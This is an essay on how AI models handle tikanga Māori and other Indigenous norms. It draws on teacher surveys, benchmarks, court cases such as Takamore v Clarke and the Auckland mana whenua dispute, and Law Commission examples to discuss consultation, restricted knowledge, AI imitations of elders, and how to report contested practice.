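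One teacher said when she asked for something specific to the region, the model "kind of just moves the words around". She had also seen ChatGPT present colonisation in a positive light. A librarian had to push a model to use Hawaiian terms and kept getting phrases about a lush tropical paradise. Another teacher got better results by asking for an answer from an Indigenous Hawaiian point of view, but thought it odd that she had to. She had already asked for the lesson in Hawaiian, and saw no reason for the model to assume she wanted a Western perspective.

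Much of what these teachers needed was very local. One taught in a rural town on Maui, where his students responded best to stories about the town. He got these stories from his wife, who grew up there. Other teachers went to elders or to a few databases that Hawaiians had built and owned. Even a better model would not have the wife's stories unless she or someone else had made them available to it.

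This is a small study of people's experiences with models that are now about two years old, so it doesn't show how often current models make these mistakes. Twelve of the 15 teachers said they would use an AI tool designed for Hawaiian immersion teaching, and the other three were unsure. But one teacher feared that AI would get Hawaiian culture wrong and then become "some kind of authority over it". Some Māori have a similar worry about companies selling their knowledge back to them.

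### Will newer models or better prompts close the gap?

One reason for optimism is that the models in these studies are not the latest. Eriksson and colleagues used GPT-6 to help review drafts of their paper, but the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.4.

The evidence on whether newer models know more about local norms is mixed. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures, though it answered without reasoning first and GPT-5 reasoned every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also reasoned, had the best correlation, so reasoning may help. Larger models don't reliably do better. On a public leaderboard for Irish, a smaller Gemini model was still beating larger ones in June, according to Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that size made no difference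 to cultural knowledge among its four middling models, although Gemini 2.0 Flash scored five times higher on knowledge than the next best model in the same test.

Better prompts could help if models already have the knowledge but fail to use it. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked information, needed a better question or were bad at turning what they knew into numbers. They tried asking more directly and changing the rating scale, but each time the models still understated the differences between societies.

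The weak correlations are a more serious problem than the understated differences, and correcting them takes information about particular places. Telling the models to exaggerate would not be enough. In the invented example, doubling Model 3's estimates would make the differences about the right size but raise its average error from 0.73 to 0.80 points, because it would be exaggerating the wrong differences. A forecaster who knows little about how societies differ should guess that they are similar.

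I expect newer models to improve a lot on norms that people have written about, and to get better at applying a norm once someone states it. NormAd, a 2024 benchmark on etiquette in 75 countries, already looks dated because it tested simple verdicts on whether conduct was acceptable. But a model can't work out the kawa of a particular marae by reasoning if the people there have only ever said it aloud. It might do very well if they told it the kawa or let it listen, but that success would come more from asking or learning from speech than from training on existing text.

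### What a test of tikanga would need

A useful test would ask the same question about several marae whose kawa differ, so that a model giving one generic answer would do badly, however sensible the answer sounded. The test would also need cases where the right response is to say that the decision belongs to the family, and cases like the dead traveller's, where what somebody says partway through changes what is tika.

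Its questions would have to stay out of training data, or models could memorise the answers. The communities that wrote them could keep them private, run the models on computers they control and publish only the scores. This would also let them leave out restricted knowledge. The Irish leaderboard is a partial precedent, since a public body that serves Irish speakers runs it with universities. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) argues more generally that Māori should have a large role in governing the design of AI systems in New Zealand, and choosing what counts as a good answer is a large part of design.

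The markers should be people who could answer the question in real life. Those who keep a marae's kawa would mark questions about it, and pūkenga would mark explanations of concepts. They should score fluency separately from accuracy, as the Igbo test did, because a fluent answer can be wrong. Where markers disagree, the results should show the spread of their scores. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues for reporting distributions instead of single verdicts whenever a test involves values people disagree about.

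All this would take a lot of people's time. If three people each marked five models' answers to 100 questions, at three minutes an answer, the marking would take 75 hours in total. With only 100 questions, a score of 50% would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The markers would also have to repeat most of the work for the next generation of models.

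## When the people who hold the norms cannot be consulted

The people who keep a marae's kawa can assess a model's answers only while they are alive, reachable and willing. The last elder who knew a ceremony may have died, the experts who know a karakia may not discuss it with outsiders, or a hospital may have to move a body at three in the morning. If an answer is right partly because these people were asked, a specification may not help in such cases.

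Consulting the people who hold the norms provides both knowledge and agreement, and one is often available when the other is not. When the elder who knew a hapū's burial customs dies, much of that knowledge is lost, but her grandchildren can still decide where to bury their father. Hospital staff at night may have the opposite problem, because they know what they should ask the family but cannot reach them.

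| Why nobody can answer | What is missing | What could stand in | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who knew have died, or the practice has lapsed | Knowledge | Records, recordings and the practice of related groups | Follow-up questions and the reasons for exceptions |
| Only trained experts may hold the knowledge | Knowledge, for everyone else | An introduction to an expert | Nothing that outsiders were meant to have |
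| The community declines | Agreement | Nothing | Whatever the system would have done with the answer |
| There is no time, or too many people are asking | Agreement, and sometimes knowledge | Instructions given in advance, or a step that people can undo | The family's say when it matters most |

### What written records can replace

The most obvious written substitute for consultation is *Te Mātāpunenga*, a compendium of references to Māori customary law that Richard Benton, Alex Frame and Paul Meredith published in 2013. It profiles more than a hundred terms, according to Legal Māori's *Using the dictionary*. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Te Mātāpunenga* lists the compendium's sources as traditional accounts, historical records, and the ways Parliament and the courts have recognised or modified the concepts since 1840.

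The compilers recorded what writers of the time asserted about the customs in the book and left readers to check it (Dickson, 2014, *Book review*). They did not judge whether the customs were "true custom". An entry can therefore show how somebody described a custom in 1890, but not that the custom is tika today. Matiu Dickson, a law lecturer from the iwi Ngāiterangi, took part in several of the discussions behind the book. Many of the Māori leaders who contributed to them have since died, so nobody could repeat the exercise with the same people.

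Some of the book's material comes from letters in which rangatira such as Rāpata Wahawaha of Ngāti Porou explained concepts to the ethnologists Elsdon Best and Percy Smith. Meredith describes finding them in Waatea News' *Te Matapunenga to drive legal debate* (2013). A leader's own words are much better evidence than an ethnologist's summary. But Wahawaha was writing to outsiders, who may not have asked about the things that mattered most to him, and he had little reason to explain what every Māori reader would have known. He had also fought on the Crown's side in the wars of the 1860s and 1870s, and his opponents might have given a different account of who had authority over whom.

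The expert evidence that Coates and Irwin-Easthope reviewed is more recent, and the witnesses gave it in proceedings where others could challenge them, but it still needs context. The Law Commission quotes two of the witnesses on how Māori society works. The Reverend Māori Marsden described each kin group as an organism whose members shared a common life. In an affidavit of January 1998, the scholar Ranginui Walker objected to accounts that made the groups seem static and treated kinship as the only basis for association. At the time, urban Māori organisations were fighting in court for a share of fisheries assets that were due to go to iwi, and a looser account of Māori groups would have helped them. Walker may well have been right, but readers would still need to know the date and the dispute if a system quoted him, and they would need his objection as well if it quoted Marsden.

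Court evidence also covers only what people litigate, which is far more often fisheries, land and water than the order of speakers at a welcome. Witnesses are also unlikely to disclose restricted knowledge in a public hearing. Older sources have further gaps. The Native Land Court's minute books, for example, mostly record what people said when they were trying to win land.

In Te Ao Māori News' *Law Commission says change needed to ease tikanga evidence into court* (2024), the Commission's president, Amokura Kawharu, says courts treat statements handed down from ancestors as hearsay, and therefore as unreliable. The law firm Chapman Tripp explains that the evidence is indirect and nobody can question its source. Kawharu wants a way to admit it, and wants tribal experts and elders to be able to testify from lived experience. This seems sensible, because a lawyer can at least ask a living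 elder, unlike a book, who taught them and whether others learned the norm differently.

A system can make up for a little of this by labelling old claims as carefully as it would label a living expert's answer, and by noting who the audience was and what the dispute was about. The Legal Māori dictionary already does something similar for words, marking terms that appear only in texts from before 1910, from 1910 to 1969, or from after 1970. A model that kept such labels would be less likely to present a Victorian description as current practice.

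### How far to trust a relative's example

When users of the Law Commission's guide have difficulty finding a similar situation within the whānau, hapū and iwi concerned, they look next to other iwi of the same waka, and only then to any iwi, hapū or whānau. A waka (canoe) here means the iwi and hapū that trace their descent from one of the canoes that brought Māori to New Zealand. The Commission presumably chose this order because closer relatives are more likely to do things the same way. It wrote this order for people who lack examples but can still consult pūkenga, so a system that used it instead of consulting anyone would rely on it more heavily than the Commission intended.

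One of the Commission's invented cases shows how this might work. Ngārimu, a hapū leader who lived most of his life near Ngāti Tuarua's marae, dies. Ngāti Tuarua and a related hapū, Ngāti Tuatahi, both want to bury him. After a long and tense discussion, they agree that he will lie with Ngāti Tuarua for two nights and then go to Ngāti Tuatahi for burial. His children want him to stay with Ngāti Tuarua. On the third night, while everyone else is at dinner, his immediate family take his body back to Ngāti Tuarua and bury it there. The two hapū must now settle the wrong. They could exchange treasures, exhume the body and rebury it with Ngāti Tuatahi, or do both.

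The Commission describes two earlier events among close kin. Ngāti Tuarua recently exhumed an ancestor to bring them home, after years of negotiation. Twenty years ago, a bereaved family from the same iwi as Ngāti Tuatahi also took a body in the night and buried it in breach of an agreement. Nobody exhumed that body, and an exchange of treasures settled the matter. The second event is more like Ngārimu's case, but the first shows that exhumation is a real possibility, so even the nearest examples don't settle the answer.

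Now suppose that nobody can be consulted and a system has found just one earlier case, in which treasures were enough. Let *a* be the chance that this case is a good guide to what the two hapū would accept. If it is, the system's guess that treasures will be enough is right 90% of the time. If it isn't, the guess is no better than a coin toss. The system's confidence should then be

0.9 × *a* + 0.5 × (1 − *a*)

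The values of *a* in the table are invented. The last column is *a* multiplied by 0.6, assuming that an old written account has a 60% chance of being faithful and is worthless if it is not.

| Where the earlier case comes from | *a* | Confidence if people who were there confirm it | Confidence from an old written account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same hapū | 0.90 | 86% | 72% |
| The same iwi | 0.75 | 80% | 68% |
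| Another iwi of the same waka | 0.50 | 70% | 62% |
| Any other iwi | 0.25 | 60% | 56% |
| No earlier case | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Confidence falls as kinship becomes more distant, but the quality of the source matters about as much. A case from another iwi of the same waka, confirmed by people who were there, is nearly as useful as an old account of the same hapū. Neither is reliable enough for telling a grieving family what will settle the matter, because the system would be wrong about three times in ten.

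Dickson's own history suggests that the table's value of *a* for the same waka may be too high. Ngāiterangi share the Mataatua canoe with Ngāti Awa and Tūhoe, among others, but colonisation affected these iwi differently. After the wars of the 1860s, Māori in Dickson's area had little contact with Pākehā, and tikanga and the language stayed strong in isolated places until about the 1940s. Conversions to the Anglican and Catholic churches, and to the Rātana faith in the 1930s, were another influence. If such differences reduced *a* to 0.25, a case from a related iwi would count for no more than a case from anywhere else.

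For some communities, the step does not exist. Many urban Māori groups, such as Te Whānau o Waipareira in West Auckland, are united by Māori identity and shared purposes rather than a single line of descent. They have no single waka to turn to, and a nearby urban marae might be a better guide than a distant relative.

The order also works better for questions about local practice than for questions about shared principles. Agreement among iwi from ten different canoes is stronger evidence that the dead are tapu than ten examples from one hapū. But that agreement would not help much in choosing between an exhumation and an exchange of treasures.

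### Rebuilding a practice that has lapsed

Mead and Temara describe tikanga as being revitalised, and the Law Commission says it is "rebuilding after a time of massive disruption". People who rebuild a practice have to make decisions as well as recover facts. Suppose a hapū wants to revive a ceremony that nobody has performed since the 1920s, and finds one account that says it lasted three nights and another that says one. A historian would ask which account is more accurate. The hapū might choose one night because most of its people now live in the city and work on Monday. If they keep holding it for one night, and this fits the principles they inherited, it becomes their tikanga, even if the historian later proves that their ancestors held it for three.

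Families can make this kind of decision too. In the Law Commission's case about the three treasures, the family could agree that the father's dying wish had permanently changed their custom, so that the youngest child would inherit from then on. The Commission thinks this unlikely because he worded his wish narrowly. In a related example, a family gave a cloak of kiwi feathers to a master weaver instead of the oldest child because it needed expert care. They also agreed to decide together what to do with it once the weaver could no longer look after it. Even a complete record of who had held the cloak before would not have contained either decision.

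A model can still help with the recovery by finding the accounts, translating them and showing where they conflict. But it could also blend them into one fluent version that people then perform as the original. A hapū that still practises a ceremony would notice the mistakes, but one that lost it a century ago has little to check the model against. *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (CBC News, March 2026) reported that AI-generated dictionaries, elders' teachings and histories were circulating online and could be harming revitalisation efforts. Some First Nations in Canada are turning to AI systems whose content the community curates and controls.

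### Restricted knowledge and refusals

While an expert in a restricted karakia is alive, a hospital can call that person and doesn't need to know the words. If the last such expert dies without a successor, the words may survive in a book, since ethnographers like Best published many karakia. But Mead and Temara say that the people who use these karakia need training and standing as well as expertise, and a reader can't get training or standing from a printed text. A model could explain what a karakia was for, but if it recited one to lift a tapu, it might persuade people that a place was safe when nobody with standing had made it so.

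A community that declines to share its tikanga has been consulted and has given an answer. Hill quotes Amber Craig, who warns that if a community gives its data to companies that "don't care about us", the data's value will leave the community. Carlson and Worrell (2026), in *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’*, found that many of the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people they surveyed or spoke with were clearly willing to refuse AI, though they did not reject technology outright.

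A single family can also refuse. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, gives the example of Kwak'wala, an Indigenous language of British Columbia whose stories pass down through family lines. A community's leaders might approve a project while a family refuses to let its stories become data.

The fallback order would do harm here. If a hapū declines to describe its burial practice, a developer who reconstructs that practice from the customs of related hapū is getting around the refusal. The developer can still use general books that Māori authors wrote for the public, because one hapū's refusal does not cover published material such as Mead's explanation of mana.

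### When there is no time to ask

Urgent cases are easier to prepare for because the people who hold the norms are usually alive and willing to talk at another time. A hospital that talks to local iwi before switching a system on can also agree with them on what staff should do until a family arrives. For anything they have not agreed, the hospital can choose the step that leaves the most options open. Staff might keep food away from the body, let any relatives present stay with it, and postpone anything irreversible. In Ngārimu's case, burial was very hard to reverse, since the earlier exhumation took years to negotiate. A system that is 70% confident might reasonably suggest a waiting room, but it should be more confident than that before suggesting a burial place.

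When the people who hold the norms get too many questions, AI can reduce their workload instead of replacing them. The Logic reports that fluent Kwak'wala elders had to do much of the transcription and proofreading of old texts by hand. The linguist Daisy Rosenblum is using software to read and convert the texts, and hopes this will give the elders more time to teach.

### AI imitations of elders

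Some people would go further and have a machine speak as the elder. The First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun, in Yukon, is building a system that comes close to this, with help from researchers at Carleton University. Elder Jimmy Johnny, who promoted the Northern Tutchone language, recorded several 3D videos of his teachings before he died. When the First Nation's heritage manager, Teresa Samson, showed his hologram at a meeting in Ottawa, she heard "a huge gasp" from the audience. "We still have a piece of him," she told The Charlatan, a student newspaper at Carleton.

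The hologram shows what Johnny chose to record. The project uses AI separately, in an interactive tool that teaches a dialect with fewer than a dozen fluent speakers left. The First Nation decides all the content. Te Ao Māori News' *Keep the fire burning* (2025) reports that other Indigenous communities will be able to copy the model, but Na-Cho Nyäk Dun's cultural content will stay off limits. Elder Walter Peter said of the machines, "You cannot pack those things around in the bush," and the project is meant to add to learning from people, not replace it.

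Carlson and Worrell showed participants a picture of an invented "AI Elder" that could advise on cultural matters. Participants asked whom it would speak for, whom it would answer to, and how it could have any real relationship with a community. These objections would apply even if all its answers were accurate, because people trust elders partly for the responsibilities they have carried over many years.

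Companies could also imitate real people who never agreed to it. Waatea News' *Concerns Raised Over Meta “Digital Ghost” Patent and Risks to Māori Data* (2026) reports Karaitiana Taiuru's objections to a Meta patent for recreating people, including the dead, from their messages and online activity. Taiuru warns that doing this without clear consent and a cultural framework could breach tikanga and undermine the mana of the person and their whānau. A patent does not mean that a product exists, but families elsewhere already make such imitations. O’Grady's *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (2026) covers a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family created an AI-generated courtroom statement depicting her late brother.

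Consent and family control answer much of Taiuru's objection. Temara, for instance, liked the idea of his grandchildren talking with an avatar of him. But his consent could not make the avatar's future answers his own. If someone asked it about a dispute that arose after his death, its answer would be a guess, and his face and voice would make the guess more convincing but no more accurate. In the table above, a case from a distant iwi justified only 60% confidence, but few grandchildren would treat an answer as that uncertain if their grandfather seemed to be giving it.

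A hoax in February 2025 showed how easily people can mistake the source of a message. *Fake Matua Kahurangi AI profile that criticises Ngāpuhi* (Natanahira, 2025) describes a post attacking the leaders of Ngāpuhi, a northern iwi, for buying expensive vehicles while their people struggled. The post carried the logo of the iwi's governing body and an AI-generated image of a Māori man with a facial moko (tattoo). People shared it more than 2,000 times. Many commenters agreed with the criticism, so its popularity did not depend only on the image. But the logo misled some readers. The governing body's chair, Mane Tahere, said that some whānau thought his organisation had written the post, and the organisation had to announce that the account was fake.

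### What a system should say

Specification fails completely in only some of these cases, and then usually for one task.

| Situation | How much fails | What the system should say | What it should decline to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who knew have died, but relatives can decide | Confidence falls | What each source claims, who made the claim, and how closely they were related | Decide for the relatives, or speak as the dead |
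| A community is reviving a practice | Records cannot settle what to do now | Where the accounts agree and conflict | Offer a blend as the authentic form |
| Restricted knowledge, with an expert living | Very little | Whom to contact | Guess the content |
| Restricted knowledge, with no expert left | The ritual itself | That it knows of nobody with the standing to perform it, and which related experts might advise | Recite or compose a substitute |
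| The community declines | Everything specific to that community | That the community prefers to answer for itself | Reconstruct its practice from other sources |
| No time to ask | Agreement is missing | The most reversible step, and that nobody has consulted the family | Treat its guess as the family's consent |

A hospital that acts overnight without the family's agreement can still seek it in the morning. Somebody with authority should tell the family what staff did and why, and ask whether anything needs putting right. If the family says the action was a hara, the hospital owes them a response, even if its software reported high confidence that the action was acceptable.

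## When practice is contested

When a hospital seeks a family's agreement about a body, relatives may want different things, and each side may believe that tikanga supports it. How an AI system can help depends on what they disagree about.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Marae can differ in practice without disagreeing. If one marae buries its dead after three days and its neighbour after one, neither has to think the other is wrong, and a system only needs to be told which marae it is dealing with.

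People may also disagree about facts, including whakapapa. In a court case over central Auckland, several iwi disagreed about whether the hapū Ngāti Rau had stayed there through the musket raids of the 1820s. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about which principle matters more, as the honey families did when they weighed helping relatives against supplying the partnership.

Another kind of dispute is about who may decide. In another of the Law Commission's invented cases, two neighbouring hapū gather pipi, a kind of shellfish, from the same bed. Ngāti Tuatoru live beside it. Ngāti Tuawhā gather there under an agreement from the early nineteenth century, which lets Ngāti Tuatoru catch flounder off Ngāti Tuawhā's land in return. When the two chiefs made the agreement, each said that his own people kept the mana and the others could have the seafood. A council must now consult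 local hapū about regulating the bed, and Ngāti Tuatoru say it should consult only them. The council cannot work out whom to consult by learning more about pipi.

Practice can be contested within one iwi too. In a case decided by the Court of Appeal of New Zealand in 2024, the Ngāti Paoa Trust Board complained that Auckland Council had wrongly failed to recognise it as the iwi's representative, and so had not notified it of a resource consent application. A different body, the Ngāti Pāoa Iwi Trust, spoke for the iwi in the case about central Auckland. A system that stores "the view of Ngāti Pāoa" therefore needs to record which body gave it.

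| What people disagree about | What could settle it | What a system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since each community follows its own tikanga | Knowing which community is involved | Ask where the event is and whose it is |
| Facts or whakapapa | Records, witnesses and genealogies | Find the evidence and show where it conflicts |
| Which principle weighs more | Discussion among the people affected | Set out what each side is relying on |
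| Who may decide | Agreement between the claimants, or a ruling by someone with authority over both | Avoid treating one claimant's answer as final |

Most disputes mix several of these. A harmless local difference can also become a dispute when two communities claim the same land or the same body.

### How two hapū decided where Ngārimu would lie

In Ngārimu's case, there were two good claims to his body before a family took it in the night. When he died, Ngāti Tuarua took him to their marae. He descended from them through his mother's mother, Aroha, and had been very close to her as a child. He had served on the marae committee for 20 years, and the hapū regarded him as a leader with authority to speak there.

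At the first welcome, a large group from Ngāti Tuatahi made a tono, a formal request for the body. Ngārimu was descended from them through his father's father, and by their tikanga he had to be buried with his father's line, as his father was. They added that Ngāti Tuarua should defer to them because the ancestor Tuatahi was Tuarua's elder sibling.

Ngārimu's children were visibly upset, since they felt closest to Ngāti Tuarua. But a bereaved family is so tapu that its members normally cannot speak during a tangihanga or help to organise it. Then an older woman of Ngāti Tuarua stood up behind the speakers and said the children would speak first on the request. The welcome stopped. The hapū allowed the family's tapu to lift briefly and heard them in the dining hall, which is a noa space. The family asked for Ngārimu to stay with Ngāti Tuarua. They then became tapu again, and the two hapū went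 back outside to argue.

Eventually both hapū agreed that Ngāti Tuatahi had the greater claim and would bury him after he had spent two nights with Ngāti Tuarua. On the third night his family broke that agreement, took him back and buried him beside Ngāti Tuarua's marae.

The Law Commission treats this as a serious wrong, although the family were Ngārimu's closest kin and had asked for something else. In its analysis, the hapū had met their duty to the family by hearing them, and the family then owed the hapū kotahitanga, or unity, which meant keeping the agreement. By breaking it, they lowered the mana of everyone involved, including Ngārimu, and breached his tapu and their own. They also remain tapu, because nobody has held the feast that normally returns a bereaved family to noa. Even so, the hapū must show the family love and generosity while they work out the utu.

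Nobody could have looked up the answer on the first morning. A good model might have predicted that the father's line would prevail, but, as with the travelling elders, a correct prediction could not have replaced the other side's agreement. The greater claim that the hapū recognised may have existed all along, but the hapū worked out the arrangement of nights as they talked, and the family had no duty to follow it until the hapū had agreed. A written specification could include the procedure, such as who makes the request and when the children speak, but not the result, because the hapū had not yet decided it.

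The procedure also has limits. It settled the matter between the hapū without reconciling the children to the result, and it depended on everyone knowing they were taking part.

### A burial where one side did not know the procedure

James Takamore, who was of Whakatōhea and Tūhoe descent, died suddenly in Christchurch on 17 August 2007, aged 55. He had lived there for 20 years with his partner, Denise Clarke, and their two children. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's judgment in *Takamore v Clarke* (2012), his mother, sister and other relatives travelled from Kutarere, in the Bay of Plenty, to ask for his body. Takamore was the eldest son, and his father was buried at Kutarere.

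The relatives pressed their request into the night, in a heated discussion that distressed Clarke and her son. The son seemed to give way reluctantly, but an uncle said the son was under pressure and they should continue the next day. When Clarke seemed reluctant to come back, the relatives took the body home, now with the uncle's support. They buried it on 21 August, before the police could serve an injunction Clarke had obtained.

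Chief Justice Sian Elias thought the relatives may have taken the son's words, followed by the family's absence, as enough acquiescence to justify their actions under tikanga. Clarke and her children had no idea that staying away might look like giving up their claim. Pou Temara, an expert witness, said tikanga "is not forced on non Maori who will not accept it".

The evidence about Takamore's wishes conflicted. He had told friends at work that he would like to be buried in a Christchurch cemetery, while his mother said he had told her he wanted to come home. Elias thought it unsafe to conclude that he had any settled wish. The majority noted that people sometimes say such things to please whoever they are talking to.

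All five judges ruled for Clarke, but they disagreed about who decides. Three held that when a family cannot agree, the executor of the will decides after considering tikanga and the views of those close to the dead person. Anyone aggrieved can then ask the High Court to judge whether the decision was appropriate. Elias and Justice William Young thought that no one had the right to decide, and that a court must resolve the dispute.

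Elias gave most weight to the life Takamore had chosen with his partner and children. His son had grown up not knowing which iwi he came from. If the family had kept up its connections with Kutarere "even slightly", she wrote, the claim based on whakapapa might well have prevailed. She also wrote that the Court's decision settled only the legal claim and did not determine what was right within either side's values.

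In both the Takamore and Ngārimu cases, relatives took a body against other people's wishes. The Law Commission finds that Ngārimu's family breached tikanga, whereas the judges accepted that Takamore's relatives had followed their own tikanga. The cases differ because the hapū had made an agreement about Ngārimu, while nobody had made one about Takamore. A record of who moved each body would not show this difference.

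A system advising Clarke that night could not have told her who was right, but it could have warned her that staying away might look like consent, and told the relatives that she might only be staying away out of distress. That would probably have helped more than a verdict, because both sides could still have acted on it.

### Two accounts of authority over Auckland

The courts faced a larger dispute when Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, who comprise three hapū, claimed mana whenua, or authority over land, in central Auckland. They objected to the Crown offering land there to other iwi in treaty settlements. They based their claim on a conquest in about 1740, marriages with the people they defeated, and keeping their fires burning on the land since then. They accepted that other groups had connections to the area, but said none shared this authority.

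In the High Court of New Zealand case *Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei Trust v Attorney-General* (2022), three neighbouring groups, the Marutūāhu confederation, Ngāi Tai ki Tāmaki and Te Ākitai Waiohua, disputed Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei's account of both the history and mana whenua. Te Ākitai Waiohua, for example, described the supposed conquest as a skirmish between close cousins, after which their people survived and re-established themselves nearby. Experts for all three groups said that iwi can often share mana whenua.

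Justice Matthew Palmer heard 35 witnesses over 11 weeks. The tikanga experts agreed that iwi share underlying principles, but that each iwi's history shapes its tikanga. Palmer found that some iwi hold mana whenua exclusively and others share it. He did not decide between the rival histories because he thought the parties could explore them better on a marae. He also refused to declare that Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei had exclusive authority as a matter of tikanga in general.

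He proposed two declarations instead. The first was that Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei "currently" have mana whenua in central Auckland according to their own tikanga, history and tradition. The second was that the tikanga of the three neighbours does not currently recognise this authority as Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei conceive of it.

Palmer confirmed his judgment in early 2023 (Waatea News, 2023). Paul Majurey, a Marutūāhu leader who was also the confederation's lawyer in the case, writes in the NZ Herald that Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei opposed the paired declarations. They appealed, alleging 37 errors of law, and later withdrew the appeal, so the Court of Appeal never ruled on Palmer's approach.

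In 2017, two of the groups, Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei and Ngāti Pāoa (a member of the Marutūāhu confederation), made a covenant through a process that followed tikanga. Each recognised the other's "lead" interests in a different part of the city. Nobody in the case questioned the covenant's validity.

Meanwhile, public bodies had to decide whom to deal with. When Auckland Council approved an expansion of Westhaven Marina, its conditions required the developer to engage with 19 iwi groups and treat them equally. Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei appealed in 2019. In July 2025 the Environment Court found that Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei had a stronger relationship with Westhaven than any of the five other groups in the case, according to the group's own press release on Scoop, *Environment Court Acknowledges The Dominance Of Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei Connection To Westhaven*. Te Ao Māori News' *Tāmaki Makaurau mana whenua butt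 heads over consultation process* (2025) reports the same finding.

The Environment Court accepted that the other relationships were valid and did not claim to declare tikanga. It compared them because it had to set conditions for the marina, and a statute required it to consider Māori relationships with the area. So an outsider can sometimes rank competing claims for one limited purpose without saying which iwi has the correct idea of mana whenua, although in this case it took six years.

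### Women speaking on the marae

People can also disagree about the kawa of their own marae. On most marae, men make the formal speeches of welcome and women make the karanga, the calls that bring visitors onto the marae. Some marae, particularly among Ngāti Porou on the East Coast, have long let women of high standing make these speeches.

Defenders of the usual rule say that the two roles are complementary, since the men cannot begin until a woman has called. Many also see the rule as protecting women, who carry the next generation. The open ground in front of the meeting house is the domain of Tūmatauenga, the god of war, and visitors there might once have turned out to be enemies. Others say that kawa belongs to the people of the marae, so outsiders with their own ideas about equality should leave it alone.

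Critics answer that the rule has never been universal. Ani Mikaere argues that colonisation taught people to rank women's roles below men's. If so, part of what is now treated as tradition came from England. The education scholar Kathie Irwin points out that some marae let Pākehā men speak but not their own women. A similar complaint became national news in 1998, when the activist Titewhai Harawira protested at Waitangi that Helen Clark, a Pākehā politician, could speak on a marae where Māori women could not.

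The argument from complementary roles is a good answer to anyone who thinks women have no part in a welcome, but a weaker one to women who want to make a request or argue a case, because people do that in the speeches. The older woman in Ngārimu's case changed the course of the day with one sentence from behind the speakers' bench, so influence does not always require a formal speech. But a woman with a longer argument might have had to rely on a man to make it for her or wait for a discussion indoors.

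Visitors can usually treat this as a local difference, and a system should tell them the current practice of the marae they are visiting. But when people of a marae want to change its kawa, the dispute is partly about who may decide, and the existing rule affects who gets heard. One marae has already set its rule aside for a bereaved family, so a system should not tell the women of another marae that the matter is closed.

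### Averaging and voting

A developer who has collected conflicting accounts of tikanga could have a system average them, follow the majority, report each account and who holds it, or stay out of the dispute until the parties settle it.

Averaging works badly even in a simplified version of the Auckland dispute. If Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei said all the authority was theirs, and each of three neighbours said the four groups shared it equally, the average would give Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei about 44% of the authority and each neighbour about 19%. None of the groups believes in that division, and it is hard to say what 44% of mana whenua would mean.

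A majority vote would favour sharing by three to one. Imposing that result would override the tikanga of Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, and Palmer wrote that one iwi cannot do this to another without impinging on its rangatiratanga. The result would also depend on who counts as a voter. Marutūāhu could have one vote or five, since the confederation has five member iwi, and Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei could have one or three.

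Voting can also produce a norm that nobody holds. In an invented example, three hapū each have a strict kawa with one allowance, and each allowance is different. A developer who takes the majority answer to each question ends up with a kawa that has no allowances, which none of the three hapū holds.

| Question | Hapū A | Hapū B | Hapū C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May women make formal speeches? | Yes | No | No | No |
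| May visitors speak in English? | No | Yes | No | No |
| May a body stay for more than three nights? | No | No | Yes | No |

The majority version has no allowances, so it is stricter than the kawa of any of the three hapū. Voting theorists call this the paradox of multiple elections. A developer could cause it without holding a vote. If people from many hapū mark a model's answers and the developer pools their marks, training will tend to push the model towards the most popular answer to each question. The model could avoid this only if its training data recorded which hapū each mark came from and its input identified the hapū it was advising.

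### Reporting each view, or staying out

Palmer's declarations are a good template for reporting each view. They name the holders of a view, the land it covers and the tradition it is based on, and the word "currently" indicates that the view may change. A system could store accounts of tikanga in the same form.

But a plain list can make unequal claims look equal. Ngarimu Blair, deputy chair of Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, told the NZ Herald that it was increasingly nonsensical to claim that Auckland has 19 mana whenua groups of equal status. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Environment Court later agreed with him about Westhaven, at least for the groups before it. A system should therefore report any such finding next to the views, along with who made it and for what purpose.

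Staying out leaves the decision with the people it belongs to. Courts can do something similar by pausing a case while the parties try a process based on tikanga, as the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts explains in *Tikanga and Aotearoa New Zealand law, āke āke āke?* The parties might call a wānanga like the one in *Ellis* and return with an agreed statement.

But they may also disagree about the process. Russell McVeagh's *Tikanga-based resolution* describes a treaty settlement, made law in 2008, in which eight iwi of the central North Island received 176,000 hectares of forest land and agreed to divide it through a process based on tikanga. In *CNI Iwi Holdings Ltd v Tuhoe Establishment Trust* (2022), they argued in the High Court of New Zealand about whether they had followed that process. Māori Law Review's *Paenga-whāwhā 2026 April* (2026) lists a Court of Appeal judgment in the same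 dispute, and its *Whiringa-ā-rangi 2026 November* (2026) lists a Supreme Court decision on leave to appeal.

### When a decision cannot wait

The eight iwi could argue for a long time because a company that they own equally holds the land for all of them and pays out the rent. Palmer similarly suggested that negotiators might "park" disputed properties while the rest of a settlement went ahead. Even with land, waiting does harm. Blair, in *We shouldn't have to fight this hard to prove our mana*, writes of the money and time his people spent on Westhaven, and of the damage to relationships that had once been close.

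A burial cannot be delayed for long, and a system that reports both views still leaves the hospital to decide who receives the body. Not taking a side favours whoever already has the body. Takamore's relatives buried him four days after he died, and a system that waited for the two sides to agree would in effect have accepted that burial.

Appealing to principles will not usually decide between the claims, because both sides tend to hold the same ones. Both of Ngārimu's hapū relied on whakapapa, one through his grandfather and the other through his grandmother. Majurey ended his article by calling for whanaungatanga to prevail, and Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei accept that their authority obliges them to look after their neighbours' connections to the land.

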